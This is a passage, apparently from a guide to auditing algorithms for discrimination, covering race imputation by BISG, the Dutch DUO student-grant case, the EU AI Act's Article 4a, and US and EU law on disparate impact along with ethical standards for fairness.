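The surname alone gives a 50% chance that the applicant is Black, and the address raises it to 75%. If the applicant instead lived in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 100,000 Black people and 5 in 100,000 of everyone else, the probability would fall to about 17%.

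The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within a racial group. This is doubtful for broad categories. Families of Vietnamese and Indian origin both count as Asian in US statistics, but they have different surnames and often live in different places.

An auditor can use these probabilities to estimate a disparity in two ways. The thresholded method assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drops anyone who doesn't exceed the cut-off for any group. The weighted method counts the applicant above as 0.75 of a Black applicant, 0.225 of a white one and 0.025 of another, then calculates each group's selection rate from these fractions.

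The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Researchers later tested imputed race on mortgage data that records borrowers' true race, and found that imputation tends to overstate disparities.

### Why the estimate goes wrong

Chen and colleagues explain the overstatement with two imaginary neighbourhoods. The high-income one has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, while the low-income one has 30 advantaged and 70 disadvantaged applicants. The auditor knows only where people live and uses a 50% cut-off, so everyone in the high-income neighbourhood is classified as advantaged and everyone in the low-income one as disadvantaged.

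Suppose the lender approves every applicant from the high-income neighbourhood and nobody from the other. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. The auditor finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

The error arises because approval varies with neighbourhood within each group. The auditor counts the loans of 30 disadvantaged applicants who live in the richer area towards the advantaged group, and the rejections of 30 advantaged applicants who live in the poorer area towards the disadvantaged group. The method therefore misclassifies the applicants whose results are least typical of their own group.

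The next table adds two lenders who treat neighbours differently by race. The second row is also from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses it. Each row gives the advantaged group's approval rate first, then the disadvantaged group's.

| High-income area | Low-income area | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
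| 70% and 80% | 20% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| 80% and 70% | 30% and 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

The weighted method gets the first row exactly right, because race makes no difference to the outcome once the neighbourhood is known. It fails in the other rows because race does make a difference there. Chen and colleagues prove that in a large sample its error for a group's approval rate is:

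error = −(average covariance, within neighbourhoods, between belonging to the group and getting approval) ÷ (the group's share of all applicants)

The covariance is negative when members of the group do worse than their neighbours. In the second row, it is −0.021 for the advantaged group in both neighbourhoods, and the group makes up half of all applicants. The method therefore overstates that group's approval rate by 0.021/0.5, or 4.2 points. It understates the other group's rate by the same amount, so the estimated gap is 8.4 points too large.

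The third row should worry auditors most. This lender prefers the advantaged group within each neighbourhood, which is close to what a discrimination audit is meant to detect, and the weighted method understates the gap by more than a quarter. On real mortgage data, with location as the only proxy, Chen and colleagues found that the weighted estimate tended to be too low. The thresholded estimate was generally too high, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. Reporting both estimates does not guarantee that the true gap lies between them, because both are too high in the second row.

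### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, start from the two datasets an auditor really has. One contains decisions, names and addresses but no race. The other, such as the census, contains race, names and addresses but no decisions. Nobody can match the two person by person. Kallus and colleagues prove that, except under very strong conditions, many different disparities fit both datasets equally well, and they show how to calculate the largest and the smallest instead of a single figure.

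For example, the auditor can see that the second lender in the table gave loans to 73 of 100 applicants in the high-income area and 27 of 100 in the low-income area, but not who the applicants were.

- **Largest gap.** All 70 advantaged applicants in the high-income area got loans, along with three disadvantaged ones. In the low-income area, all 27 loans went to advantaged applicants. The totals are 97 of 100 and 3 of 100, a gap of 94 points.
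- **Smallest gap.** All 30 disadvantaged applicants in the high-income area got loans, and so did 27 in the low-income area. The totals are 43 of 100 advantaged applicants and 57 of 100 disadvantaged ones, a gap of −14 points.

The difference between the groups could therefore be anywhere from −14 to +94 points, so the auditor can't tell which group did better. For the first lender, the difference must be exactly 40 points, because everyone in a neighbourhood got the same result.

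Better proxies also narrow the range. If the neighbourhoods were split 95 to 5 instead of 70 to 30, with the same 73 and 27 approvals, the range would be 36 to 56 points. That would establish a disparity without any assumption about how the lender treats neighbours. Kallus and colleagues found that stronger proxies narrowed the range in two real applications, mortgage lending and dosing of the blood thinner warfarin. They provide error margins for the ends of the range, since both datasets may be samples.

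They call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious", which seems harsh. A regulator deciding whether to open an investigation needs some idea of the likely size of the gap, and a range of 108 points doesn't provide one. An auditor can report the full range first and then a narrower one under a stated assumption. For example, if the lender never favours the disadvantaged group over its neighbours, then by Chen and colleagues' formula the weighted estimate is a lower limit on the gap. This holds for the third lender, whose true gap of 30 points is above the estimate of 21.6, but not for the second, which breaks the assumption. The auditor therefore has to state the assumption next to the figure.

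### Linked records and the Dutch student grants

DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to June 2023, it checked for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. Its risk profile gave every recipient 0 to 180 points, with more points for students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. DUO staff then went down the list and picked students by hand, and a contractor visited their homes. If DUO decided that a student lived elsewhere, it reclaimed the money and could impose a fine.

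In June 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students who contested these decisions had a migration background. A spokesman replied that DUO didn't know students' backgrounds and didn't select on them, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). This was true. DUO had not collected data on students' origin, because of the GDPR.

The accountancy firm PwC, which investigated for the education ministry, had to use neighbourhood statistics. PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked applicants from areas with many residents of migrant origin more often than the risk profile would predict. Because of this finding, the government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before anyone knew how large the disparity was.

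DUO had also hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, and asked the national statistics office to link the records. As Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* describes, DUO sent the office each student's citizen number, education, age, distance from their parents, risk category and the result of any check or appeal. The office added the countries where the students and their parents were born. It returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld figures for groups of fewer than ten people. DUO and the auditors never saw any individual student's origin.

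Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the 2014 grant recipients through the process. Students count as having a non-European background if they, or at least one parent, were born outside Europe. The data request covered totals for 1,401 groups, including every combination of education, age and distance. The data arrived ten months after the minister announced the investigations.

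| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background | Their rate divided by that of students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Flagged as high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Picked by staff for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | |

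About 3.2% of students with a non-European background were picked for a visit, against roughly 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. Most of the disparity arose after the model had run. Among students the profile had flagged, staff picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. That ratio is a little less certain than the others because the breakdown by risk category covers about 3,180 students rather than 2,810, possibly because some planned visits never took place.

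In 2019, the profile flagged students with a non-European background 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, but staff still picked them 3.6 times as often. An audit of the score alone would have cleared the profile. The 0.9 ratio is partly an artefact, because the profile put students in a separate "unknown" category if it had no address for their parents, and many refugees and other immigrants were in that category. The children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among the students flagged as high risk.

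Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and did not investigate how the disparity arose in the manual step. The working instructions are a plausible cause. They excluded student houses from visits, and staff also considered whether a student was registered with relatives. A lawyer for several of the accused students told journalists that students from ethnic minorities are more likely to live with a brother or an aunt.

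DUO looked much harder for misuse among students with a non-European background, so the last row of the table doesn't show that they cheated more. This is the problem of selective labels again. DUO also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, but these were too small to compare misuse by origin.

Totals have other limits. The auditors could use only the combinations they had requested in advance, and the office counts the grandchildren of migrants as being of Dutch origin. But the linked data were a clear improvement on the neighbourhood statistics. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament, acknowledges that the distortion appeared even stronger than PwC's study had suggested, although the two methods are not directly comparable.

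### Searching without any group data

Holstege and colleagues used the same case to test a method that needs no data on origin. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters that the system treats differently. To avoid false alarms, it forms the clusters on 80% of the data and tests the differences on the other 20%.

It found three clusters among 214,599 students in 2014. The profile had flagged 50% of the students in one, 19% in another and 3% in the third. The researchers then used the statistics office's totals to estimate that 41%, 17% and 10% of the students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European background.

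This evidence is weaker than it looks because the clusters are based on education, age and distance, the three inputs of the profile. The software was therefore bound to find that students with high-scoring characteristics had high scores. Only the official data connected those characteristics with origin. Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for human experts. An auditor without group data can use it to decide which students to ask about.

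### What the findings led to

In October 2024, a Dutch court ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit because the selection process was indirectly discriminatory. The minister expected other courts to agree. Two weeks later, he announced that DUO would cancel all fines and repayment demands resulting from that process between 2012 and June 2023, for about 10,000 students. The government expected to repay €47 million, or about €4,700 per case, and to spend another €14 million to carry this out, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025).

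In the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter of 2 April, the minister accepts that the state is liable and will also offer damages. DUO had selected nearly 25,000 students for visits. The state will offer €500 to those who had a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to those who also had to pay. The ministry expects this to cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and aims to finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the evidence against them was unlawful too.

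### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

DUO could use a national register, but private companies usually can't, and until recently EU law gave most companies little room to collect the data themselves. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems (the organisations that develop them or put them on the market) use special categories of data to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a and has been in force since 27 July.

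Article 4a covers two sets of organisations:

- Providers of high-risk systems may process the data where this is strictly necessary for the bias checks that the Act requires of them.
- Deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models may do so where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

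Organisations in the second set have permission but no duty, since Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for them to look for bias. For both, the processing must be exceptional, the GDPR continues to apply, and all six of these conditions must hold:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
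3. Strict, documented access controls ensure that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records of processing explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

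The first condition in effect ranks the four routes, because an agency that can get totals from a statistics office, as DUO did, would probably struggle to show that it needs individual records. The fourth condition makes external audits awkward. Article 4a doesn't define "other parties", so a cautious company may refuse to give the data to an outside auditor, who would then have to send the company the analysis code and get back only the results. It is also doubtful whether a table of points written by hand, like DUO's, counts as an AI system. If it doesn't, Article 4a doesn't help its operator.

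### Privacy against measurement

The objection to collecting this data is that a file compiled to protect a minority is also a list of its members. Someone may steal it, a later government may demand it, or the operator may be tempted to use it in the decisions themselves. The EU's data protection bodies accept the aim, but in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026 they asked legislators to restrict such processing to cases where it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is sufficiently serious, as Mondaq reports. Most of the six conditions address theft and reuse. Only the requirement to delete the data would help much if the law changed.

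The reply is that discrimination must be measured before anyone can correct it. The regulation's preamble calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest. DUO's defence in 2023 shows what happens without measurement. After eleven years of using the profile, the agency offered its ignorance of students' backgrounds as evidence that it was treating them fairly.

The Dutch case also shows that the two sides are less opposed than they seem, at least in a country with a good population register. The statistics office already had the sensitive data, and the auditors needed only totals. Lenders and employers in countries without such a register face a harder choice between asking people which group they belong to and guessing it.

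DUO lacked data, and by its own account it had also not formally evaluated its approach to fraud since 2012. It could have used the random samples of 2014 and 2017 to test whether the profile worked, without knowing anyone's origin. When researchers later used the samples for this test, they found that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use in the profile.

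## What counts as discrimination in law and in ethics?

The Dutch court ruled against DUO without needing to find that anyone at the agency meant to disadvantage students with a migration background. Under the US credit rule that took effect in July 2026, intent would be the main question. The same selection rates can therefore be strong evidence under one law and nearly useless under another, so the auditor has to establish which legal standard applies before deciding what to measure.

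### Disparate treatment in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to treat someone worse "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An audit can show that the attribute itself changes a system's output, for example because the model takes sex as an input, or because two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get different scores. It can also show that somebody chose a neutral feature to keep a group out, but this requires emails, design notes or testimony, which no calculation can replace.

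A gap in selection rates rarely proves disparate treatment on its own, but it can support other evidence. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted as evidence statistics about a trucking company's workforce together with the experiences of individual workers.

The ban also limits how an operator may reduce a gap between groups. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer that followed an auditor's recommendation to lower the pass mark for women would therefore break the law.

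### Disparate impact, stage by stage

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had little to do with performing the jobs. The Court held that they were unlawful even without a discriminatory motive. Congress wrote a three-stage test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

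| Stage | Who must prove it | What they must prove | What an audit must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The person complaining | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | Outcomes by group at the challenged step, and evidence that this step produced the gap |
| Justification | The employer | The practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity | Evidence that the score relates to performance in this job |
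| Alternative | The person complaining | Another practice would serve the employer with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it | A worked alternative, tested on comparable applicants |

The outcome of the first stage can depend on which step of the selection process is examined. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The agency then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates, and argued that this final result cleared it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance regardless of how well the others did. An audit of a screening score therefore has to examine the screening step itself, even if the final hiring figures look equal.

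The audit also needs the right comparison group. *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose better-paid staff were mostly white. The Court held that comparing the two workforces did not show discrimination, because many cannery workers might not have been qualified for the better-paid jobs or might not have applied for them. It also required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

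Separating the elements of a model with hundreds of inputs is hard. But Title VII allows a court to treat a decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. An auditor can probably rely on this to test a score as a whole, while still separating the score from the recruiter's decision that follows it.

At the second stage, an employer must show that the score predicts something the job requires, so the gap between target variable and construct becomes a legal problem. The third stage depends on whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, so the timing of an audit matters. An employer that has read a report describing an equally good model with a smaller disparity will find it harder to claim later that it never had the choice.

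### What US agencies have changed

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to avoid disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing bans on disparate impact. An executive order can't amend a statute, however. The effect of an agency's reduced enforcement therefore depends on where the ban comes from, which differs between areas of law.

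| Area | Source of the ban on disparate impact | What federal agencies have done | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | Statute, since 1991 | The Justice Department issued a narrow reading in June 2026, and the EEOC plans to withdraw its guidelines | Applicants can sue under the statute |
| Housing, including mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | The Supreme Court's reading of the statute in 2015 | The 2025 order tells agencies to give enforcement low priority | People can sue under the Court's ruling |
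| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | A regulation based largely on legislative history | The CFPB removed it from the regulation on 21 July 2026 | Borrowers can sue but must persuade a court that the statute covers it |
| Programmes that receive federal money (Title VI) | Agency regulations only | The Justice Department repealed parts of its own in December 2025 | Very little, since private people have been unable to enforce such regulations since 2001 |

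In credit, the ban on discriminatory effects rested on the statute's legislative history, which regulators took as showing that Congress wanted the approach in *Griggs* to apply to lending too. The CFPB now holds that the statute, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other grounds, covers only discriminatory treatment. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's analysis, notes that courts don't have to defer to this reading. Twenty-one state attorneys general opposed the change, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. For now, a US lender whose model uses postcodes for ordinary commercial reasons probably faces little risk of CFPB action, but it could still lose a private lawsuit.

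The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also stopped bringing disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC has taken down its online guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI hiring tools. On 28 October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which are common inputs to screening software. It said employers could keep lawful practices they had adopted in response to that guidance.

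### The Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures are the source of the four-fifths rule. Four federal agencies adopted them in 1978 to explain when a test has an adverse impact and how an employer can prove that the test is job-related. They are an interpretation of Title VII and never had the force of a statute. The EEOC says that under Title VII it can issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

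The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines in two parts. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reported in July 2026 that the agency expected to issue a final rule in November rescinding the interpretive part, effective January 2027. The recordkeeping part needs a separate rule and public comment. The proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of early December, the EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule, so the Guidelines remain in place. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how the other agencies apply them.

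Employers may have more to lose from this than the people who sue them. Liability for disparate impact and the employer's defence would both survive because they are in the statute, but employers would lose an officially approved method of proving that defence. Ogletree Deakins considers it an open question whether courts would still find the old methods persuasive and advises employers to keep their validation records. Auditors should keep theirs too, since a case about a model used today may reach a judge years from now.

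### The constitutional dispute

The most ambitious attack on disparate impact is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch. It concludes that the EEOC's long-standing approach is unconstitutional. It argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination it could not practise itself. On its reasoning, disparate-impact liability creates that pressure because nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so nearly every employer risks a lawsuit, and the easiest way to avoid one is to balance the workforce by race.

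Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, and it narrows each stage of the test. On its reading, the person complaining must prove that a specific practice caused the gap between groups. The employer needs only a rational business purpose for the practice, and ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Any alternative practice must work as well as the employer's, including on cost, and reasonable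 doubt about this favours the employer.

Former EEOC leaders published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They say the Supreme Court has applied both bans for decades without finding a conflict. They say the Office of Legal Counsel relies instead on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about drawing voting districts by race that they consider too different to settle a question about hiring. They also object that the Office offers no evidence that employers do make race-based decisions under this pressure.

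The main question is whether a duty to justify a disparity amounts to pressure to remove it by making decisions based on race. An employer can always justify the disparity in a race-neutral way, by showing that the test fits the job. Burrows, a former EEOC chair and one of the leaders who signed the reply, treats job fit as the central question of the law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel answers that showing this fit is too expensive. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document in a study correlating scores with job performance, and 19 even for a test that samples the work itself. That is a good reason to simplify the Guidelines, but a weaker one for presuming that every aptitude test is job-related. Under such a presumption, a hiring model trained on biased ratings could easily qualify as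 job-related.

The worry about race-conscious decisions has some basis, though. To keep its promise about impact ratios, pymetrics had to accept or reject models according to their results by race and sex. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That argument is hard to reconcile with the third stage of the statute, which penalises employers for refusing an alternative with less disparity. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. The safest time to compare models is therefore before any of them has scored a real applicant.

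The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not bind courts or stop private lawsuits. It also does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. Under the opinion, disparate impact law protects majority groups as well, so an audit should include results for white and male applicants. If an auditor can identify the step that caused a gap and show an alternative that works equally well at the same cost, the evidence will be useful under either reading of the law.

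A Supreme Court ruling could change the law on this. Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split* reports that the justices will decide what evidence people need to show that a neutral school admissions policy is racially discriminatory. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could also affect employment law.

### State laws

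Several states have their own bans on disparate impact, and federal agencies can't withdraw those.

- **New York.** The Human Rights Law covers employment and credit. On the day the CFPB published its rule, the state's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful, as Greenberg Traurig notes.
- **Illinois.** The Human Rights Act also reaches disparate impact in credit. Since January 2026 it has expressly forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group.
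- **New Jersey.** The Law Against Discrimination covers employment, housing and lending, and the state adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025.
- **California.** The Fair Employment and Housing Act covers disparate impact at work, and regulations in force since October 2025 apply it to automated decisions.

An employer that hires across the country has to meet the strictest of these laws wherever it applies.

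Colorado, by contrast, has narrowed its law. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB26-189, which drops both duties. The new law (described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*) takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

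The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, for instance by ranking applicants for a job or a loan. The company using the tool must tell people in advance. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the case. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

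Nothing in that list requires a company to compare groups, so a company could send every notice on time and never learn that its model rejects twice as many women as men. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply. If someone wins a claim under them, the new law divides liability between the developer and the user of the tool according to fault, and voids contract terms that would shift this liability. Companies must also keep compliance records for at least three years, which may help an auditor reconstruct what happened.

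### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law also separates treatment from effects, but it puts more of the burden of proof on the operator. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the operator has to prove there was none.

| Step | Legal question | What an audit must show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | Did someone fare worse than another person in a comparable situation, because of a protected ground? | The result for two people who differ only in the attribute, or in something inseparable from it |
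| Indirect discrimination | Does a neutral rule put members of a group at a particular disadvantage? | Outcomes by group among the people to whom the rule applies |
| Legitimate aim | Does the rule serve a real and lawful purpose? | A documented aim that existed before the dispute |
| Appropriate means | Does the rule achieve that aim? | Evidence that the score predicts what the operator says it does |
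| Necessary means | Could the operator achieve the aim with less harm, and is the remaining harm proportionate? | A comparison with other models and with simpler measures |

A case about electricity meters shows the steps in order. In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the supplier CHEZ had mounted the meters six to seven metres above the ground, where customers couldn't read them. Elsewhere it mounted them no higher than 1.70 metres. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma herself, complained.

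In 2015 the EU Court of Justice ruled that CHEZ's practice of placing meters high in one district would be direct discrimination if the company had chosen the district because of its residents' ethnic origin. The Bulgarian court could count as evidence the company's remarks about Roma customers and its failure to document the tampering. If ethnic origin was not the reason, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, and high meters might achieve it, but the Bulgarian court had to ask whether other measures would too. Even if none would, it had to weigh the aim against the stigma for a whole district, most of whose residents had not tampered with any meters. The Court of Justice thought the practice probably could not be justified.

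The same questions apply to a fraud model that raises everyone's score in one postcode. DUO's risk profile was weak at the fourth step in the table, because two of its three inputs were poor predictors of misuse.

Direct discrimination in the EU doesn't require a bad motive, and an operator can justify it only under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job. The law allows a broader defence mainly for age. The EU Court has also treated a criterion inseparable from a protected attribute as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. A model that penalises an employment gap coded as maternity leave would probably discriminate directly for the same reason. Penalising a feature that is merely more common among women would normally fall under indirect discrimination.

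EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The directives use the phrase "particular disadvantage", and the Court held in the meters case that this doesn't have to be especially serious. How large a gap must be is uncertain, as *Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows. The case concerned a rule that British workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court doubted that this gap was large enough by itself, but said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. Britain's highest court later found the gap large enough, but held that the government had justified it.

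The auditor therefore can't report that a system "passes" EU law at a given ratio. The report should give the size of the gap, its uncertainty and how it has changed over several years. It should also cover alternatives, even if nobody has complained, because an EU operator has to show that its own practice was necessary, whereas in the US the claimant has to find a better one.

### What the EU AI Act adds

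The AI Act regulates how organisations build and run AI systems but leaves the definition of discrimination to the equality directives. Its requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments of July 2026 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively.

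From then on, a provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the next round of training data. (Article 4a governs the use of sensitive data for such checks.)

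The Act sets no maximum disparity and doesn't specify which groups' outcomes must be equal. A provider could document its data carefully and still sell a hiring model that indirectly discriminates. The directives already apply to that model, regardless of the Act's timetable.

### Where the law runs out

The law permits some disparities and does not address others, such as most gaps by income. If an operator still wants to know whether its system is fair, the auditor needs a standard that someone can state and defend.

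Three ethical ideas recur. Equal treatment of like cases means that people who are alike in relevant ways should get the same decision. Equal burden of error means that no group should suffer more than its share of the system's mistakes. Correction of past disadvantage means that institutions should not pass on the effects of earlier injustice, and perhaps should repair them. An auditor would compare different people under each idea.

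A hypothetical bank approves personal loans using a single cut-off on a repayment score. A generation ago, banks refused to serve Group B, and its members still have lower savings and shorter credit histories. In a trial, the bank lent to 100 applicants from each group regardless of score and recorded who repaid, so it can compare those results with the decisions its cut-off would have made.

| | Group A | Group B |
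|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 80 | 60 |
| Repaid, but the cut-off would have refused them | 8 | 24 |
| Did not repay | 20 | 40 |
| Did not repay, but the cut-off would have approved them | 6 | 4 |
| Approved by the cut-off in total | 78 | 40 |

| Ethical idea | Comparison in words | Result for this bank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of like cases | Among applicants with the same finances, do members of both groups get the same answer? | Yes, because the same file gets the same score and faces the same cut-off |
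| Equal burden of error | Among people who would repay, does the bank turn away a larger share of one group? | Yes, 40% of Group B and 10% of Group A |
| Correction of past disadvantage | Among all applicants, does one group get fewer loans because of how institutions treated it before? | Probably, since 40 members of Group B get a loan and 78 of Group A |

Equal treatment is the easiest idea to explain to a rejected applicant, and it is close to the law on disparate treatment. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide who counts as alike. The bank treats two people with short credit histories identically, but one may have only just started earning, while the other comes from a family that no bank would serve. If exclusion produced the second person's short history, treating both people the same preserves that exclusion.

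Equal burden of error fits cases where people are harmed because the institution knows too little about them. The bank refuses 24 reliable borrowers in Group B, who did nothing wrong, because it can't tell them from people who will default. But the comparison also depends on who applies. If another 20 very safe members of Group B applied and got loans, the share of the group's reliable borrowers whom the bank refuses would fall from 40% to 30%, though the bank would treat the original 24 as before. An auditor who uses this comparison has to check whether a change in that share comes from the model or from the applicants.

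The case for correction is that a bank profits from a market that past discrimination shaped, and that its refusals help keep Group B poor. One objection is that today's applicants from Group A would bear some of the burden without having caused the harm. Another is that some members of Group B need no help. The most practical objection is that a loan someone can't repay leaves them worse off.

The bank can't satisfy all three ideas by moving its cut-offs. Suppose it lowers the cut-off for Group B until it refuses only 6 of the 60 reliable borrowers, which means it also approves 14 of the 40 who default. The burden of error is now equal, because the bank refuses 10% of reliable borrowers in each group. But if two applicants have the same score, between the two cut-offs, the bank refuses the one from Group A and approves the one from Group B, so it no longer treats like cases alike. Group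 B still gets fewer loans, 68 against 78, and ten more of its members default than before.

Collecting better information might help more. If the bank asked all applicants for their rent payment records, it might recognise many of the 24 reliable borrowers without applying a different rule to anyone. An auditor should suggest looking for such a remedy before asking the bank to choose between the three ideas.

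US credit law also restricts the choice, because separate cut-offs for racial groups would be disparate treatment. Lenders used to have more freedom in special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but since July 2026 for-profit lenders may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. Greenberg Traurig explains that programmes for particular areas or income levels are still possible. EU law allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, so a European bank would have to check national law.

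For most lending audits, equal burden of error seems the best main comparison because the bank can reduce its own mistakes. Equal treatment can serve as a second check. How much past injustice a private lender should repair is a political question. The auditor can show the downsides of each answer and whom it would help, but has no special authority to pick one.

### Recording whose concerns count

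All three comparisons cover only applicants, but a loan affects other people too. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an algorithmic auditing firm, uses an "ethical matrix" to identify them. She and the philosopher Hanna Gunn adapted it in 2020 from a tool that the bioethicist Ben Mepham developed in the 1990s for decisions about food and farming. The rows list everyone with a stake in the system, and the columns list their concerns. The auditor fills in each cell, ideally after talking to the people in that row, and colours it by how serious the problem is. For the invented bank, part of the matrix might look like this.

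| | Wrong refusals | Loans that borrowers can't repay | Explanation and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from Group A | Green: 8 of 80 reliable borrowers refused | Amber: 6 defaults | Amber: the refusal letter gives only a score |
| Applicants from Group B | Red: 24 of 60 reliable borrowers refused | Amber: 4 defaults now, 14 with a lower cut-off | Red: a short credit history gives them little to appeal with |
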